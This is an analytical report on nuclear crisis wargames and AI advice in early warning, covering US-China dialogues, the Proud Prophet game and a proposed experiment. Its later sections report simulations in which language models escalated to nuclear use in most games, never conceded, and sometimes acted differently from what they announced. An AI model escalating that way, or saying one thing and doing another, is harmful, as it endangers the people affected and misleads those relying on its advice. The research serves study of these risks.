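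Participants did not have to decide whether to believe a warning, so the exercise provides their opinions about risk rather than evidence of how they would behave. The descriptions they read also influence those opinions. In the first imagined world, for example, AI errors have already caused nuclear near misses over Ukraine and Taiwan. Participants who have just read this are likely to name false alarms as a serious risk.

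Organisers who want to use the format with rival states would have to change the scenario as well as the language. Russian or Pakistani participants would probably object to a world in which their countries are the reckless ones, and IST asks participants not to "fight the scenario". Organisers could use invented countries instead, or let each delegation write its own version of the fourth world and then compare the versions. They would need IST's written permission to use the materials.

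The original workshop was largely American. IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists a former head of Strategic Command, Pentagon and Air Force officials in charge of nuclear command systems, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. It names no Chinese or Russian participants.

The conclusions in IST's account of the day come mainly from remarks by its chief executive, Philip Reiner, about the institute's work on the subject. He said that military purchasing can't keep up with AI, and that the people who run nuclear command systems hesitate to add it because they doubt the quality of the data. He still expected AI to "seep into" warning, intelligence and planning. He also saw no established way for countries to signal credibly to one another about AI. Players from rival states would be most useful on that problem.

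In the project's 2026 phase, the former Pentagon official Rebecca Hersman chairs a working group on global perspectives. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) lists the group's 20 members, who include specialists in Chinese security (Tong Zhao), Russian security (Oleg Shakirov), Indian security (Manpreet Sethi) and Pakistani security (Feroz Khan). All four of the project's working groups were due to attend an 83-person plenary meeting in Washington in May. IST promised final recommendations by late 2026, but its June announcement contains no findings from the global perspectives group.

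### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions when they met in Lima in November 2024. Brookings (2025) says its Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing had already identified this as common ground. That dialogue began in 2019, and in 2024 the two teams published a joint glossary of AI terms. The dialogue may have helped, but Pranay Vaddi, who was the White House's senior arms control official, said the American government had also spent a couple of years seeking such a statement.

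In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Vaddi says he wouldn't call the result of the Lima meeting an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. That sentence was narrower than the 2022 American policy, which promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover early warning. The Lima sentence is about the decision itself, so a country could let an AI declare that an attack was under way and still honour it, as long as a person gave the order.

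A joint exercise could test whether two rival states understand "human control" in the same way. Organisers might describe a scenario in which an AI recommends a strike and the leader has 60 seconds to approve it, then ask each team separately whether a human is in control. If the answers differed, the governments would learn this before a crisis.

Official talks on AI between the United States and China have been rare. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue, two years after the last official meeting. In September the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

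Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent arrangement modelled on the two countries' military talks on maritime safety. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The two countries may also need to practise using the channel, because in the Bahrain simulations Purple had a working hotline and chose not to answer it.

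### Candour and secrecy

Unofficial participants can say things that governments can't, but it is often hard to tell whether they are being frank. The Japan Times (2024) describes talks in which Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said they were "absolutely convinced" that China could win without nuclear weapons. They may have believed this, but it doesn't answer the question, which was about a war that China was losing.

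An exercise makes it harder for participants to just repeat the official line, because the organisers can announce that the conventional war is going badly and ask the team what it will do next. Players may still follow that line, especially if they expect colleagues at home to hear what they said. Using invented countries makes it somewhat easier to speak freely, though in Bahrain several participants objected to the opening airstrike even with fictional names.

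Both governments also use these meetings to gather intelligence. The former official in DefenseScoop's article assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing, and an intelligence report would get it there faster. That reasoning is less reassuring for exercises, where players reveal not only the messages they chose to send but also how they think under pressure.

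The talks can also stop. CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, says a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on nuclear dialogues with China. The agency ended its support in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and China had refused official talks.

Countries can limit the exposure by discussing safeguards while keeping their own weaknesses private. In October 2025, American and Asian experts met Chinese experts and officials in Beijing to discuss "fail-safe" measures, which prevent the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), participants agreed that each country could review its own systems without negotiating, accepting inspections or sharing the results. They listed weaknesses created by AI among the topics for future cooperation and planned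 to meet again around October 2026. Private reviews could make both countries safer, but they give each country little new reason to believe the other's claim of machine error.

Organisers can invent the sensors and their error rates to protect technical secrets, but the players still show their rivals how they make decisions. If an exercise showed that a country's officers won't recommend a launch on satellite data alone and always wait for radar, a rival that fears a mistaken launch would be reassured, while one planning an attack would learn to jam the radars. A government may want its rival to know that it waits for a second sensor, but not how long it is prepared to wait.

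## How far do the results carry over to a real crisis?

Researchers can't check an exercise against a real launch decision made with AI advice, because none is known. They can only judge how each difference between the exercise and a real crisis might affect the players.

### A warning the players expect

People who join an exercise on nuclear warning expect an alarm. In the earlier example, an alarm raises an officer's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 9 per cent. For a player who assumes that half of all exercise scenarios involve a real attack, the same alarm raises the estimate from 50 to 99 per cent. This player could launch without trusting the machine any more than the officer does. Another player might suspect a trick and dismiss the alarm. Both players are partly guessing what the organisers have planned, which a president in a real crisis would not have to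 do.

The players also aren't the people who would decide in a real crisis. Organisers can recruit retired generals and serving advisers, but rarely a head of state, and many studies use students or the public. Reddie, Booth and colleagues report in *Wargames as Data* (2023) that scholars disagree about how much this matters. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians did, so results from the public may not apply to soldiers, or results from soldiers to presidents.

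In most exercises, players read a line of text about the AI, often with a stated accuracy. A real officer might have used the system for years and seen it fail, and that experience may have much more influence than a figure in a briefing. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The briefing described a new AI-enabled weapon as either more or less accurate, which made no detectable difference to the teams' recommendations. The players may have ignored the description, or the game may have been too small to show its effect. If half the teams received each version, the game could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more in how often teams chose an action.

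Organisers also have to guess at the procedures, because these are secret. If the real conference call gives the president less time than The Nuclear Biscuit does, or includes an officer whose job is to question the warning, the choices people made in that simulation could be a poor guide to those made in a real crisis. Governments know the real procedures, but organisers steer many of their exercises away from nuclear use, and others effectively end once it begins, according to *Exercising Armageddon*, an Air University note proposing research on the subject.

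### Realism, control and the number of runs

Reddie and colleagues describe a "trilemma" for wargame designers, who want a game that answers a clear question, resembles the real world and keeps players engaged. Improving one of these often harms another.

Realistic detail can bring in beliefs that the designers aren't trying to measure. In SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame with invented countries, players treated the large nation at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the board had no such labels. But if designers remove detail, players may get bored and choose carelessly.

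Researchers need more runs when players have more freedom. If 48 teams each choose one of three responses, an average of 16 teams choose each response, which is enough to notice a large shift. With 24 responses to choose from, as in the first round of the CSIS games, the average is two.

The International Crisis War Game gave up some realism for control by scripting the opponent. In Island Intercept, a game about cyber operations around Taiwan, people play both the American and Chinese sides, and an umpire rolls dice to settle the results. Players face the consequences of their moves, but they may also play caricatures of Washington and Beijing. Its designers use it to find ideas that they then test in a survey experiment.

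Rautenbach recommends simple, repeatable games and compares them to chess, which leaves room for creativity within strict rules. He also argues that wargames reflect real decisions better than surveys do because players face the consequences of their choices. This argument is plausible, but nobody can test it for nuclear war. It also applies less to games such as the International Crisis War Game, which leave out consequences to make teams easier to compare.

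### What a single game can reveal

One run of a game can be enough to show that something is possible. Panda and Reddie (2026) write in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that when a game is run only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, including which intelligence they discount. They consider the discussion afterwards essential because players can explain their reasoning.

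In one of the Bahrain simulations, a team hurriedly bombed an air base, and its rival took this as an attack on its nuclear forces. Two simulations can't show how often India and Pakistan would make this mistake, but a planner who had never thought of it can now check the target list for bases with nuclear-capable aircraft. Players can also think of options that the organisers overlooked.

A few runs can reveal a danger more easily than they can rule one out. If a certain misreading happens in 5 per cent of crises, 20 independent games have about a 64 per cent chance of producing it at least once. But if it never appears in 20 games, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. Organisers also need to check whether their own rules caused what they saw. A misunderstanding that arises only because they banned phone calls is weak evidence about countries with a working hotline.

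### Did Proud Prophet change American policy?

Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon wargame held in 1983, is a famous example of a single game that supposedly changed policy. Jones (2026), writing for the US Army War College, reports that several hundred people took part in 12 days of round-the-clock play. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on nuclear bargaining, suggested the game and directed the umpires. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions through stand-ins. Unlike the recent public exercises, the game involved two of the president's most senior advisers and used a modified version of the real war plan.

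The Soviet team began with a biological attack on Bonn and later used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When Soviet forces started to break through in Germany, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons, and both sides moved on to larger ones. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out nuclear strike, and the simulated war killed half a billion people.

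The players became angry, and the last message in the game was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." Lawyers, Guns & Money's *nuclear war games* (2024) points out that real leaders might be just as angry, although nuclear strategy assumes they will act rationally.

Rautenbach writes that the game contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Little public evidence supports this. The Pentagon declassified the official report without its findings, so Jones relies mainly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, and Phillip Karber, who helped create it. According to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey abandoned launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons because of the game.

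Both men were in a position to know, but they were part of the project and may overrate its influence. President Reagan had already declared in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". American presidents still have the option to launch under attack, so any change on that point was incomplete or didn't last. The game may well have changed what Weinberger and Vessey thought, but its effect on policy is unproven.

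Jones also says the result showed that the American players misunderstood Soviet doctrine, because the Soviet team answered limited nuclear strikes with massive retaliation instead of accepting a ceasefire. But Pentagon staff, intelligence analysts and others played the Soviet team, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game showed that the two teams had different ideas of how Soviet leaders would react, but not which team was right.

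### Can language models replace scarce experts?

Experts like those in Proud Prophet are hard to recruit, while a language model can play hundreds of games in hours. Automated players existed long before language models. In the 1980s, RAND built a wargame in which rule-based programs called "Sam" and "Ivan" made decisions for the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Air University's summary of a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, the rules became too opaque for government users to interpret or control, so they stopped using the programs as a practical tool.

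Lamparth and colleagues compared their human teams with three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Each model wrote the discussion for a whole team and then chose from the same 21 actions as the human teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the human teams did. This was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of these matches may hide small differences that a comparison with only 48 human teams could not detect.

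The models were also poor at imitating particular kinds of people. The researchers told them that every member of a team was a strict pacifist or, in other runs, an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised disagreement, and Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in their discussions. Researchers could not have used these models to study how a cautious adviser affects a hawkish team.

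Lamparth and colleagues expected newer models to write better discussions. But researchers would still have to compare each new model with people, since more runs can't correct a consistent difference between them:

average squared error = bias² + variance of one run ÷ number of runs

Suppose 30 per cent of human teams would launch in a scenario, but a model launches in 60 per cent of runs (both figures are invented). A thousand runs of the model would usually give an estimate within about three points of 60 per cent, which is about 30 points too high. Thirty human teams would usually give an estimate within 16 points of the correct 30 per cent.

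### Nuclear use in 95 per cent of games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

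In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent the crisis escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level and the game's random accidents raised it.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline may have caused the difference, but Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios.

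Under the game's rules, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that a model's opportunity might not come again. People trying to win under these rules might have used nuclear weapons often too. Payne had no human players for comparison, so we can't conclude from the 95 per cent figure that the models were more aggressive than people.

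Panda and Reddie object to treating such games as evidence about human decisions at all, and suggest that the models escalate because of their training material. Classic works on nuclear strategy contain a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials express more of their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would learn mainly from the public statements.

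A later test, published in War on the Rocks, suggests a different cause. Models played two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

This suggests that the objective mattered, but each version was run only a few times. The game also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's gave them a menu, so either difference could explain why the first two versions stayed calmer than his games. Researchers could separate the two by running the same crisis with and without the objective, and with and without the menu. The training material could still matter if a model trained mostly on writing about coercion uses coercion only when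 it has something to win.

### From playing a leader to advising one

Games played only by AI models can suggest ideas about human decisions, but confirming those ideas requires studying people. The games reveal more about the models themselves, which matters if governments use similar models as advisers. Even then, playing a leader who is trying to win is a different task from assessing a warning. The Red and Blue test suggests that designers of an advisory system should pay close attention to the goal they give it. A model told to protect the ability to retaliate may give different advice from the same model told to avoid a mistaken war.

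The danger also depends on whether people follow the advice. If the AI affects decisions only when it recommends a launch, then for a given number of false alarms:

added risk of a mistaken launch = how often the AI recommends launching × how much this raises the launch rate

Suppose the AI recommends launching in 10 per cent of false alarms, and its recommendation raises the launch rate in those cases by 23 percentage points, as a reliable-looking AI's did in Tao's mostly non-expert sample. The AI would then add about 2.3 mistaken launches per 100 false alarms. Tests of models can help to estimate how often the AI would recommend launching, but measuring how that advice affects decisions requires human participants.

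### A stronger study

A stronger study would recruit players who have worked in early warning, military command or national security. It would compare how they respond to the same advice from a human and from an AI, both when the warning is true and when it is false. Each would play alone, so that one persuasive person couldn't decide the result for a whole group.

Organisers would tell players that one crisis in 100 leads to an attack, and that the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of crises without one. Players would see only the crises in which the alarm sounds. About half of those alarms should be real, so the organisers could use equal numbers of true and false warnings without misleading them. Players would no longer have to guess how often the organisers had planned an attack.

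The organisers would randomly assign each player an AI adviser, a human adviser or none. Both advisers would use the same wording and have the same track record, which players would learn through practice rounds instead of from an accuracy figure. Both would sometimes recommend a launch on a false warning and sometimes dismiss a real one. As in the earlier proposal for testing deadlines, players would have either five or 15 minutes. They would estimate the chance of attack before and after hearing the advice, then decide what to do.

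Detecting a rise in launches from 30 to 50 per cent takes about 93 people per group, as calculated earlier for deadlines. Researchers could use the same 186 players to compare the two advisers and the two deadlines, and another 93 would have no adviser. They would need about four times as many players with advisers, or 744, to find out whether a short deadline changes the gap between trust in the AI and trust in the human, for an effect of the same size. That is far more than the 214 experts Lamparth and colleagues recruited, so they might have to study this question with members of the public and check the result with a smaller group of experts.

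Presidents don't usually decide alone, so the researchers should also run a few team games with live opponents and interview the players afterwards. As Panda and Reddie suggest, language models could draft scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and find patterns in the transcripts, with people checking the results.

Before the first session, the researchers would publish their hypotheses, the number of players and the planned analysis. They would keep the injects secret until the last session, then release them along with the advisers' error rates and every decision, with the players' names removed. Readers could then check what players knew, which they can't do for BOUNDAR(ies). They could also count choices that the published results of the International Crisis War Game leave out.

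A government could run the same study in secret with its real procedures and serving officers, and publish only how often the officers followed each adviser. If they followed false AI warnings much less often than the players in the public study did, researchers would know that the public result overstated the danger for those officers, even without learning which procedure made the difference.
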